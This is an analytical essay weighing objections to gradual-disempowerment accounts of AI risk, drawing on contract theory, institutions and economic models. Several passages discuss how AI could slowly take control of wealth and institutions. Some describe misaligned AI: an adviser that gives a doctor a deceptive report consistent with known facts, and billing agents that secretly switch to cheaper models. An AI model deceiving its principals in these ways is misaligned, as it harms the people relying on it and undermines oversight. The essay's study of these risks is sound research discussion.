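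Kulveit comes closest to a self-sealing argument when he writes that the way careers and funding steer researchers away from the topic "itself illustrates some of the points about gradual disempowerment." This is a fair example of how institutions shape thought, but it is little if any evidence that humanity will lose control, because researchers would also neglect the argument if it were weak. One commenter had received the paper from a fairly senior person at a large technology company, whose job now depended on AI and who was alarmed by the paper. If neglect by such people counted as evidence for the argument, their alarm would have to count as evidence against it.

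### When the evidence comes late

Defenders have a better reply than an appeal to psychology. A claim can be true even if there is little early evidence to distinguish it from the alternatives. Slow diseases are a fair comparison. HIV was spreading in the United States in the 1970s, before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. Many people had something like flu a few weeks after infection and then felt well for years. Someone who warned in 1978 that a fatal infection was spreading among healthy people would have been right, but would have had almost no evidence.

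Evidence for a slow-failure story can be weak at first and strong later. Suppose that, late in the process, an elected government orders its automated ministries to change course and they carry on as before. If this has a probability of 0.60 under the story and 0.03 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a reader who had given the story a 20% chance should raise that to about 83%. By then, however, it may be too late to act on the evidence.

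The philosopher of science John Norton (2025) points out in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that atomic theory was unfalsifiable for most of its history because atoms were too small for anyone to detect. He thinks it would have been crude to dismiss the theory as pseudoscience. But he calls the weakness "properly a concern," and says that atomic theories were plausible speculation without significant support until evidence arrived in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

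If the early stage of a slow failure looks like ordinary politics, defenders of these stories can't cite lobbying, captured regulators and flattering crime figures as support, because these are about as likely whether or not the stories are true. Similarly, a week of fever in 1978 was no sign of HIV, because so many people without the virus had one too. Until more distinctive evidence arrives, the case for the stories has to rest on the reasons for expecting institutions to stop serving people they don't need. Critics, in turn, can't count a few calm years as strong evidence against the stories, because the early years in them are mostly calm.

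The medical comparison also makes the stories look stronger than they are in one respect. Doctors now know the course of HIV from millions of earlier patients, and since 1985 they have had a blood test that detects the infection long before AIDS develops. Nobody has watched a society go through an entire slow failure, and no comparable test exists. Barnett and colleagues reasonably ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence. The equivalent for slow failure would be a prediction about something that should change while humans are still in charge, such as the medical-school closures one would expect from Clarke's account.

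In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses a case from the study of the Earth's distant past to argue that researchers can reasonably use an absence of evidence even when nobody was confident of finding any, because it leads them to investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. If the medical schools stayed full, investigators would know to check the assumption that governments and companies stop paying to train people whose work they no longer need.

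## The objection that these are old problems of markets and bureaucracies

Captured regulators and flattering statistics are much older than AI, so some critics conclude that the slow-failure stories merely describe how markets and bureaucracies have always worked. If they are right, experts on competition law and public administration are the people to consult, and there is little need for a separate field of research on losing control to AI.

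People often treat three different claims as this one objection, though a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that technologists who fear AI are really afraid of capitalism. The second is that corporations are already a kind of AI. The third is that AI is a social technology, meaning a system for organizing relations among people, and belongs in the same category as markets, bureaucracies and democracy.

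### The fear as a projection

The science fiction writer Chiang (2017) argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that the destructive AI technologists imagine behaves as they do. Silicon Valley, he says, has unconsciously created "a devil in their own image." His example is Elon Musk's warning about an AI that is asked to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang notes that a superintelligent AI could as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician working on obscure theorems. The strawberry picker instead resembles a startup, which tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. It also lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. In his view, the people who run companies have this ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

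Chiang considers whether technology companies spread fear of AI deliberately, to distract people from their own conduct. He rejects this because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to spread it, was complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fear is sincere but reflects the people who hold it rather than a real threat.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that the AI in these stories resembles markets and companies, but he rejects Chiang's conclusion. Evolution favors whatever leaves more offspring, markets favor whatever makes money, and elections favor whatever wins votes. Facebook's employees know that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander expects future AI to be in a similar position. He compares Chiang's argument to saying that fusion power plants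 are impossible because stars already run on fusion. Stars are evidence that fusion works, and a company that harms people while pursuing profit is likewise evidence that an organization can know what people value and disregard it.

Alexander also thinks anyone can invent an explanation of this kind. For example, one could say that the physicists who studied chain reactions were projecting their own lives onto atoms, because they set off the events that led to the atomic bomb. The history also doesn't fit, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry before technology billionaires took it up.

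Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to introduce the subject. They were partly right, but Chiang also writes that nobody needs to worry about Google's AI research division, so Alexander had reason to read him as dismissing the risk.

The charge of projection fits the slow-failure stories badly, whatever its merits against the strawberry story. It assumes a hidden fear of companies, but Christiano's Part I criticizes companies openly. Chiang's main worry in 2017 was the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Christiano could agree with much of that and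 still ask what happens when companies have much better technology.

### Corporations as slow AI

Stross (2018), another science fiction writer, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk he gave at a hacker conference in 2017. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain first let people register a company for a fee. A corporation pursues goals, replaces its employees as a body replaces cells, and can dismiss even its chief executive. Whatever else it does, it has to bring in money, or it will go bankrupt or a stronger company will buy it.

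A writer at Boing Boing (2017) praised the talk and credited both Stross and Chiang with the view that corporations are slow AIs and that technology billionaires project their fears of business onto computers. Stross does call Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind." But he uses the comparison differently, taking the history of corporations as a discouraging guide to how well people will control AI.

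Stross's main example is cars, which had no standard seat belts in the 1950s and no crumple zones in the 1970s. Regulation made them much safer, though road accidents were still killing about 1.25 million people a year when he spoke. He thinks regulators will keep failing in two ways. They may have to hire from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it, and then serve its interests. They may also act too late. The European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company's founding, when it had already spread around the world. Stross expects the law to do even worse with AI that changes faster than courts and legislatures can act.

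Stross dismisses stories about self-directed superintelligence, yet his comparison supports a version of slow failure in which AI makes an old problem harder to control. He also mentions that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half and are now automating their work ever faster. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis emphasize this change much more than he does.

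### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have made the most careful version of the objection. In 2023 an internet meme depicted chatbots as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against their creators. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accepted the comparison but argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older shoggoths.

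*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) gives the longer argument. Markets condense vast knowledge into prices, so a car maker needs to know what a battery costs but not how miners extract lithium. Bureaucracies sort people and their problems into categories. Democracies turn the opinions of millions into polls and election results. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, condense what people have written. Some technologists await a "Singularity," when machines will transform human life beyond recognition. Farrell follows Shalizi in saying that it happened one or two centuries ago, with industrialization. He writes that AI won't overturn us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already." This isn't a reassurance, because he includes "or any less" and calls the older systems terrifying as well as indispensable.

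Two years later the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans joined them to write *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They argue that a large model is less like an intelligent agent than like print or a library catalog, because it lets people use what others have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants. They grant that future AI systems might be more like agents, but treat these as a separate question. That question is now harder to set aside because developers run large models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

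*AI as Social Technology* (2026), which Farrell and Shalizi wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of this objection. Its central idea is coarse-graining, which means making a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep the features that matter. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Large societies need much more elaborate versions, such as prices, census categories and economic statistics. A proxy like reported crime is also a coarse-graining, and it becomes a target when someone judges the police by it.

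Every simplification leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it all at a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked technical.

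AI models are coarse-grainings too. Their developers train them to do well on average, so they do worse on rare or new cases, and their output may not show it. Farrell and Shalizi ask what happens when an institution that already simplifies the world adopts a machine that simplifies it differently. A benefits officer with an unusual case can rethink what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm may simply apply the boundary it has learned. The American armed services use such different vocabularies that the Pentagon has a program to reconcile them. AI could translate between them very well, but some of the vocabulary differences reflect real differences in how the services operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until something went wrong.

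Leaders and officials would also continue to compete for control. Chinese leaders judge provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, so the officials manipulate the figures. Leaders might use AI reports to detect this, but the officials' subordinates write many of the documents the AI would rely on. Farrell and Shalizi don't predict which side would win.

Farrell and Shalizi are most critical of the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, will replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Officials do much more than carry out orders. In the first half of the twentieth century, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation could show how much of one was worth giving up for the other. Officials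 at every level make such choices and keep adjusting to one another. Farrell and Shalizi think that better optimization can't settle political disputes like these.

Farrell and Shalizi advise researchers to stop arguing about whether and when AI will transform the human condition, and to study how AI and existing institutions change each other. Researchers should find out when AI makes up for what a bureaucracy misses and when both miss the same things, what new problems come from combining them, and who gains or loses power. Farrell and Shalizi want computer scientists and social scientists to do this work together and ask the same questions about markets and democracy. They offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope. They say they are neither testing their approach against predictions about AGI nor forecasting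 the future.

Much of this is compatible with slow failure. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that very large changes may already be under way, and that citizens may struggle to say what AI is doing to them, as the farmers struggled to say what the grading of grain was doing to them. Christiano similarly expects the public to become less able to see what its problems are. The disagreement is over whether AI can replace officials. If it can't, governments will go on needing them, and one of the premises of Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment fails.

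That defense is weaker than it looks, because a government can dismiss officials before any machine can do their work well. Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway. Farrell and Shalizi tell the story to show how bad ideas about AI affect policy, but it also suggests that institutions could stop relying on people because leaders believe in a replacement, whether or not it works well.

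### Systems that run on people

In *On Shoggothim*, a note on the *Economist* essay, Shalizi (2023) writes that markets, corporations and states don't just use the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings." Kulveit and colleagues would agree, but they argue that AI could change this.

Defenders of the slow-failure stories can therefore accept a large part of the objection, as Christiano did when he compared the early loss of control to corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers has kept the old bad incentives in check. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." In his account, Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth.

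So the disagreement is over whether AI speeds up an old trend or removes what limited it. If AI only speeds up the trend, competition law, audits and elections are still the right remedies, though governments will have to apply them faster. If AI removes the limit, these remedies may weaken, because they have worked partly through people's ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

Dependence on people may not have been the limit. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, and used violence to make them work. Being needed gave enslaved people some protection against being killed but none against being exploited. Defenders can answer that slavery lost out to freer and more productive arrangements, which is roughly Duvenaud's point about growth. If so, competition between states protected people as much as dependence on them did. Countries whose rulers live on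 oil revenue and need little from their citizens provide a partial test.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also objected that if people own the AI systems, they receive all the profits and could end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. But ownership is only as secure as the courts and governments that enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to drift. Duvenaud also imagined citizens whose only income is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. He expected many of them to become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give them more.

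### One tax office, two forecasts

Suppose a country gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages, and its tax office replaces most of its clerks with AI. Ministers judge the office by how much it collects for each dollar it spends, and for years it has preferred to audit people who can't afford a good accountant.

Someone who thinks AI continues an old trend would expect the office to audit more of these people, because each audit now costs almost nothing, and to make new kinds of mistakes about people with unusual incomes. Accountants would start to use AI against the office. Newspapers would report the worst cases, a court would rule against the office, and parliament would change the target. The harm would grow as the office used more AI and shrink after each reform.

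Someone who thinks AI removes a limit would expect all of this at first. But as AI takes over work elsewhere in the economy, wages shrink, and the share of revenue that comes from taxing them falls from 50% to 5%. A few companies that run AI systems pay most of the rest. At the beginning, if the office had treated people badly enough to reduce taxable wages by a tenth, the treasury would have lost 5% of its revenue. Now it would lose 0.5%. A finance minister who can deal with only some complaints has good reason to handle the companies' complaints first. The office also has few clerks left who could leak a document or refuse an order. On this view, the office treats ordinary people worse even as its AI becomes more accurate, and the kinds of reform that used to work no longer do.

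The two forecasts agree about the early years, and the limit would weaken gradually. If wage taxes fell from 50% to 40% of revenue, a 10% drop in wages would still reduce revenue by 4%, compared with 5% before. For a long time, a break from the old problems could look like little more than those problems getting somewhat worse. The break would be easier to recognize if two countries used the same software and only one still depended on wage taxes.

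### Whether ordinary problems are manageable

Ordinary institutions have done terrible things, even though calling a danger ordinary makes it sound manageable. Farrell and Shalizi mention that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The mechanism was a common one, since local officials everywhere are tempted to report good news to their superiors.

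The famine is also a problem for Duvenaud's argument, because the Chinese state badly needed the peasants who died. In the early 1960s the leadership retreated and took less grain, which fits the idea that a state can't starve its farmers indefinitely. But if the state's dependence on farmers did limit the harm, it did so only after tens of millions of people had died.

Other failures were less deadly and easier to repair. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis were building. They also credit editors, peer review and libel law with tempering the effects of print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission with doing the same for markets. People inside and outside the industries worked for these safeguards over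 long periods and had to keep revising them.

This record gives critics of the slow-failure stories a fair argument. Two centuries of markets and bureaucracies have brought famines, crashes and millions of road deaths, but humanity hasn't permanently lost its influence over these systems, and most people are far richer than their ancestors in 1800. Kulveit and colleagues would credit much of this to the systems' dependence on people, but a critic could credit reformers. The two explanations overlap, because reformers often used the power that dependence gave them. Workers who won shorter hours relied heavily on strikes, which are useless against an employer who no longer needs workers. But Americans got deposit insurance and car safety standards through Congress, and automation alone wouldn't take away anyone's vote.

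## The objection from the economics of delegation

Christiano compared the early loss of control to what economists call principal-agent problems. A principal delegates a task to an agent, as a patient does to a surgeon or shareholders do to a manager. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, and may want different things. Robin Hanson thinks economists' findings about these problems make Christiano's story unlikely.

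*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example of how the losses arise. An agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. If he does nothing, the principal gets nothing. Moderate effort produces either 1 or 7 for the principal with equal chances, an average of 4. Hard work produces 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise, an average of 6.

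If the principal could watch the agent, she would pay him 2 for working hard and keep 4. But she sees only the result, and a poor result might be bad luck. Her best contract pays him 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. Hard work then earns him 2.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than it costs him. Moderate effort would also leave him 0.5 ahead, but in the model he breaks the tie in her favor by working hard. She keeps 3.5 on average. His extra 0.5 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

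Rents are only part of the cost of delegating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats Jensen and Meckling's 1976 list of the costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

### Hanson's argument

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reads *What failure looks like* as a prediction of agency failure, in which people get less of what they want from the AI systems that work for them. He sets aside an older worry that AI systems will earn more than people, save their earnings and eventually own most capital, because he doesn't think Christiano fears this.

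Hanson finds it plausible that when people delegate twice as much and get about twice the value, they also lose about twice as much to agency problems. If AI follows the same pattern, people lose more as it becomes more capable, but their gains increase by much more. Christiano's story, as Hanson reads it, requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than they started.

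Hanson knows of no research on agency showing that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter. Economists have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They usually model agents as reasoning perfectly, and these agents typically extract only modest rents.

Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help run the kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that choosing a more capable adviser would leave the child worse off on average, and even less obvious that the most capable advisers would leave the child worst off. He suspects the opposite. He allows that something about AI might make it an exception, but says those who think so must argue for it, because Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principal-agent problems. He adds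 that even severe problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them long before anyone knows the details.

### How large the losses would have to be

Suppose an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10% of it, so she keeps 90. If a more capable agent produces 1,000 and she still loses 10%, she keeps 900. To be worse off than before, her loss would have to rise from 10 to more than 910, or 91% of output. That threshold would be 55% if output merely doubled and 99.1% if it grew a hundredfold, so the more AI produces, the larger the share people have to lose before they are poorer than they were.

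Contract theory doesn't rule out losses this large. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2025) report in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* that, with a single agent, the total value available divided by what the principal receives can be as high as the number of actions the agent can choose from. An agent with 12 possible actions could therefore leave the principal with as little as a twelfth of the value, or about 8%. A smarter agent presumably has more possible actions, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence is harmless.

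But it is a worst case, and the examples behind such results are peculiar. Dütting and colleagues show that a simple contract giving the agent a fixed share of output works well unless the agent has many options that differ enormously in cost and in what they produce. In the family of examples where these contracts fail, the principal's take stays at 1 while the total value available keeps rising, so she ends up no poorer but misses almost all the potential gain.

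### Wealth and influence

Christiano's story ends with human values as a weak force among many. Replying to Hanson in the comments on Overcoming Bias, he said he didn't think this differed much from AI systems owning most capital, the worry that Hanson had set aside. If the concern is losing influence, the threshold is far below 91%. A principal who loses 60% of 1,000 keeps 400, more than four times what she had before, but if the agent captures the other 600, it becomes richer than she is.

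Even ordinary rents could have this effect in time. Suppose AI systems capture 10% of all income and save all of it, while people save 5% of the remaining 90%. Out of every $1,000 of income, AI systems add $100 to their capital and people add $45. More than two-thirds of new capital would then belong to AI systems, although people never lost more than a tenth of their income to them. This requires AI systems that can own things. As long as companies own the systems, the companies collect the rents, and the result looks more like power concentration.

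Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economics of delegation in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020) and asked Christiano about Hanson's reading. Christiano told them that his story doesn't need unusually high rents. He compared AI to a rising China, which reduces Americans' share of influence but makes them richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency rents are too narrow a measure. Rents cover what agents gain from a job, but the main loss in Christiano's story comes later, from what agents do with those gains. For example, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the harm to the employer doesn't count as an agency rent.

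This reply defends the story by making it less dramatic. Christiano had written that people would get richer "for a while," which suggests that they later get poorer. Carlier and Davidson acknowledge that Hanson's interpretation was reasonable. Hanson also objected that an essay about manipulation and misleading measures describes agency problems, not just a change in relative wealth. On the revised reading, people could be richer than ever and still have little say over the future. Elsewhere, Hanson compared humans living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who mostly need their hosts to respect their property. Someone content with a comfortable retirement may not regard Christiano's outcome as a catastrophe.

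### Enforcing the contract

A comfortable retirement depends on someone protecting the retirees' property, and Christiano answered that "property rights aren't that secure." The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised the same problem using the history of real child monarchs. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old King Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at business, where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. In politics, agents have often taken everything because nobody could stop them.

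The deposed kings show that an agency failure can be total, but they are poor evidence that clever agents are more dangerous than dull ones, because Armstrong picked rulers who had lost their thrones. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Hanson likewise replied that a few betrayals by smart agents don't show that smarter agents cause larger problems on average.

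Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce agreements with AI, and would stop using it. One commenter replied that this assumes part of what is in dispute. Another commenter thought Armstrong was taking the word "contract" too literally. In this commenter's view, people will set an AI system's goals directly, so its "contract" is whatever goals it ends up with, and it will pursue them without a court's enforcement. Enforcement then matters less than whether the goals are right.

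Work on present-day AI agents supports parts of both positions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that these agents lack the legal identity that lets a court hold a person or company to a contract. It is also hard to hold a human responsible for everything an agent does, because few legal systems make people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds that bonuses and fines work on people because people want money, but an AI system may not. Programming it to want money would create the conflict of interest that the contract was supposed to prevent.

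An agent without selfish motives can still do its principal serious harm. It may be incompetent, or act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) does not assume that AI has intentions. It describes personal assistants that recommend more expensive products to users they infer are wealthy, in the most extreme cases even after the user has asked them not to. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) examines agents that charge by the amount of computing they do, which gives them an incentive to overthink easy problems or secretly switch to a cheaper model. These familiar problems have known remedies, such as paying for results, and courts still have jurisdiction over the companies involved. So far, these look like the ordinary agency problems that Hanson would expect.

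### Competition between agents and between principals

A monarch is safer with several candidates for adviser than with one. Carlier and Davidson expect competition to limit the rents of AI agents, perhaps more than those of people, because copying software is easier than training a worker. An example from Dütting and colleagues suggests why competition might not remove rents altogether. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of 2.5 instead of 3. He would then be better off making a moderate effort than working hard, and the principal would keep only 2.75 on average instead of 3.5, so she does better to pay the rent.

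Hadfield and Koh give reasons for both optimism and worry. Developers may be able to build agents that never shirk, which would remove one of the main sources of rents. But researchers have found that independent pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, with evidence from the German retail gasoline market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Hanson himself lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder.

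Competition between principals can also work against them. Christiano replied to the monarch example that the child monarch suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer to advisers on matters too complex for a child to follow, and gives them more influence each time. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which smarter agents leave both rivals worse off.

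In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) have since modeled a different way for competition to lead to disaster. In their economy, machines make both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine's software sets how much of each it makes. Occasionally an error produces software that makes slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for such machines, firms use them less, and the faulty design dies out.

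If buyers have to rely on noisy signals of performance, small errors get through. A smaller error gives a machine less of an advantage in multiplying, but its effect on the price shrinks much faster, so for a small enough error the advantage outweighs the effect on price. This happens with any signals that are less than perfect. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

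Marginal Revolution's post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomed an earlier draft with the words "we finally have a model of some of these claims." It also suggested changes to the model that might avert the disaster, such as letting costs rise as machines multiply or giving humans better contracts to offer them. The model also has no government that could restrict the machines. It still weakens Hanson's case, because he had relied on the absence of models with catastrophic results. But the machines in the model don't need to be clever, so it doesn't support the claim that intelligence itself makes agents worse.

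### Judging the results

Rohin Shah objected that the standard models can't show delegation harming people, because they assume a rational principal, who does at least as well by delegating as by keeping control. In the version that Dütting and colleagues describe, every result is also worth at least zero to her before she pays the agent. Such a model can show how much gain she misses, but its assumptions exclude disasters.

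Christiano made the related point that economists assume both the principal and the agent are infinitely smart. He expected a less capable principal to suffer losses like those caused by hidden information. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's effort, and that agents don't earn huge rents in models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents. Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. A reader complained that they hadn't described their search. Even if they missed several papers, there would be little basis for predicting what happens when the agent is far more rational than the principal.

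The economist Daniel Garrett explained to Carlier and Davidson why they would learn little from filling this gap with models of a principal who doesn't know everything the agent can do. Suppose a government rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, and believes that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do it. If some chemical reaction would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, the AI would earn the reward for using that reaction too. The disaster follows as soon as the economist includes the reaction in the model. But the model can't establish whether such reactions exist or whether people would overlook them, which is the real question.

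Hanson disagreed, writing that real agency problems already involve plenty of unawareness and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow directly. He also corrected the review's claim that he considered the literature strong evidence against high rents, since he had argued only about the burden of proof. Later work gives some support to his view that such models can be informative. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) identifies conditions under which an agent gains by keeping the principal unaware of relevant options, because she then becomes willing to grant him higher rents. This result gives little reason to think that better-informed agents are safer.

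Dütting and colleagues also describe a more reassuring result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, about a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Suppose that, in their earlier example, she pays the agent half of whatever he produces, and he can earn 1 after costs from actions she knows about. If he prefers an action she has never thought of, it must also earn him at least 1 after costs. His half of the output must then average at least 1, so her half must too.

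However, Carroll's guarantee covers only what the contract counts as output, so it protects people from surprising methods but not from a bad proxy such as reported crime.

Checking an agent's advice against known facts may not help much either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who knows that a treatment would help 40% of patients and harm the rest. An AI system receives one new fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An aligned system reports this, and the doctor treats the right people. A misaligned system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That is also 40% of all patients, so the report agrees with everything the doctor knows, and she treats the larger group,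 whom the treatment harms, instead of the smaller group, who need it.

In practice, the doctor would eventually discover the lie from the patients' health. The danger is greater when results come late or are hard to interpret, as with advice on which candidate would improve a society. Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting how many cases the AI can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, a fact that singles out 1% of them can lead the doctor to mistreat at most 1%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that delegating a particular task can be worthwhile despite moderate misalignment, while delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

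Hanson's expectation that losses will grow roughly in line with gains is reasonable for work such as selling goods or preparing tax returns, where people can check the results, replace the agent and go to court. Christiano expects people to hand over the checking as well, once the systems become too complicated for them. The existing models mostly assume that people still do the checking, so they give little reason to demand more proof from those who fear what would happen otherwise.

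## The objection that no separate risk remains

Some critics take AI catastrophe seriously but think the slow version adds little to the dangers researchers already study. Tom Davidson, who helped write the review of the economics of delegation, published *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes from a couple of days spent on the gradual disempowerment paper. He concludes that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He finds gradual disempowerment useful as a way of looking at those two dangers but doesn't consider it an important risk of its own.

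Other writers sort the risks in a similar way. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned AGI would create its own catastrophic risk, because the people controlling it would have more power than anyone could be trusted with. *Extreme power concentration* treats gradual disempowerment as part of the earlier discussion of concentrated power.

Davidson does think there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI is aligned. He guesses, without a calculation, that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If someone put those risks at 20%, the separate risk would be 2%, which is still high for a permanent loss that affects everyone. One of the paper's authors objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, not as likely as the leading ones. Davidson thought this was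 fair and qualified his summary.

### Owning the machines

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic power when they stop earning wages. Davidson answers that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, those wages could fall to the cost of running the systems because it is easy to make more of them, which would leave them nothing to save. If the systems' wages stay higher than that, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

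Davidson also doesn't see why competition would make owners give up their property. An owner can let AI make as much money as possible, with no supervision, and still own the proceeds. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, he expects wealth to become very concentrated, but among humans.

Ian Turner pointed out in an earlier discussion of the paper that this assumes people earn about as much on their capital as AI systems would earn on theirs. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and everyone reinvests all their income. If AI systems earn 10% a year and humans earn 5%, AI systems will own half of the capital after about 99 years. But in Davidson's account, people have AI to invest for them, so the gap in returns should close unless those systems are misaligned.

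*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes another way for AI to gain resources. If a company run by an AI is doing well, its human owner might reasonably reward the AI by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. But an AI with goals that differ from its owner's is misaligned in Davidson's sense, so this route supports his way of sorting the risks.

Kulveit mainly replied that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This shows that losing property would do more harm, but not that people would be more likely to lose it.

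Kulveit also argued that money can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the revenue, but he no longer controls either.

In Duvenaud's analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but the representatives can't always create wealth as freely as other humans, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud invited readers to say where the analogy fails. One weak point is that the representatives start at a disadvantage, whereas Davidson expects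 people's AI systems to compete on equal terms.

### Culture and the state

AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects people with money to decide what sells. He thinks some will fall for manipulative content, but that they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than the people in India and Pakistan who run them. Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems producing culture, and that ideas that were bad for Musk had mostly reduced his influence. Ownership gives less protection than Davidson's answer suggests, because people who own media companies already compete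 to produce clickbait.

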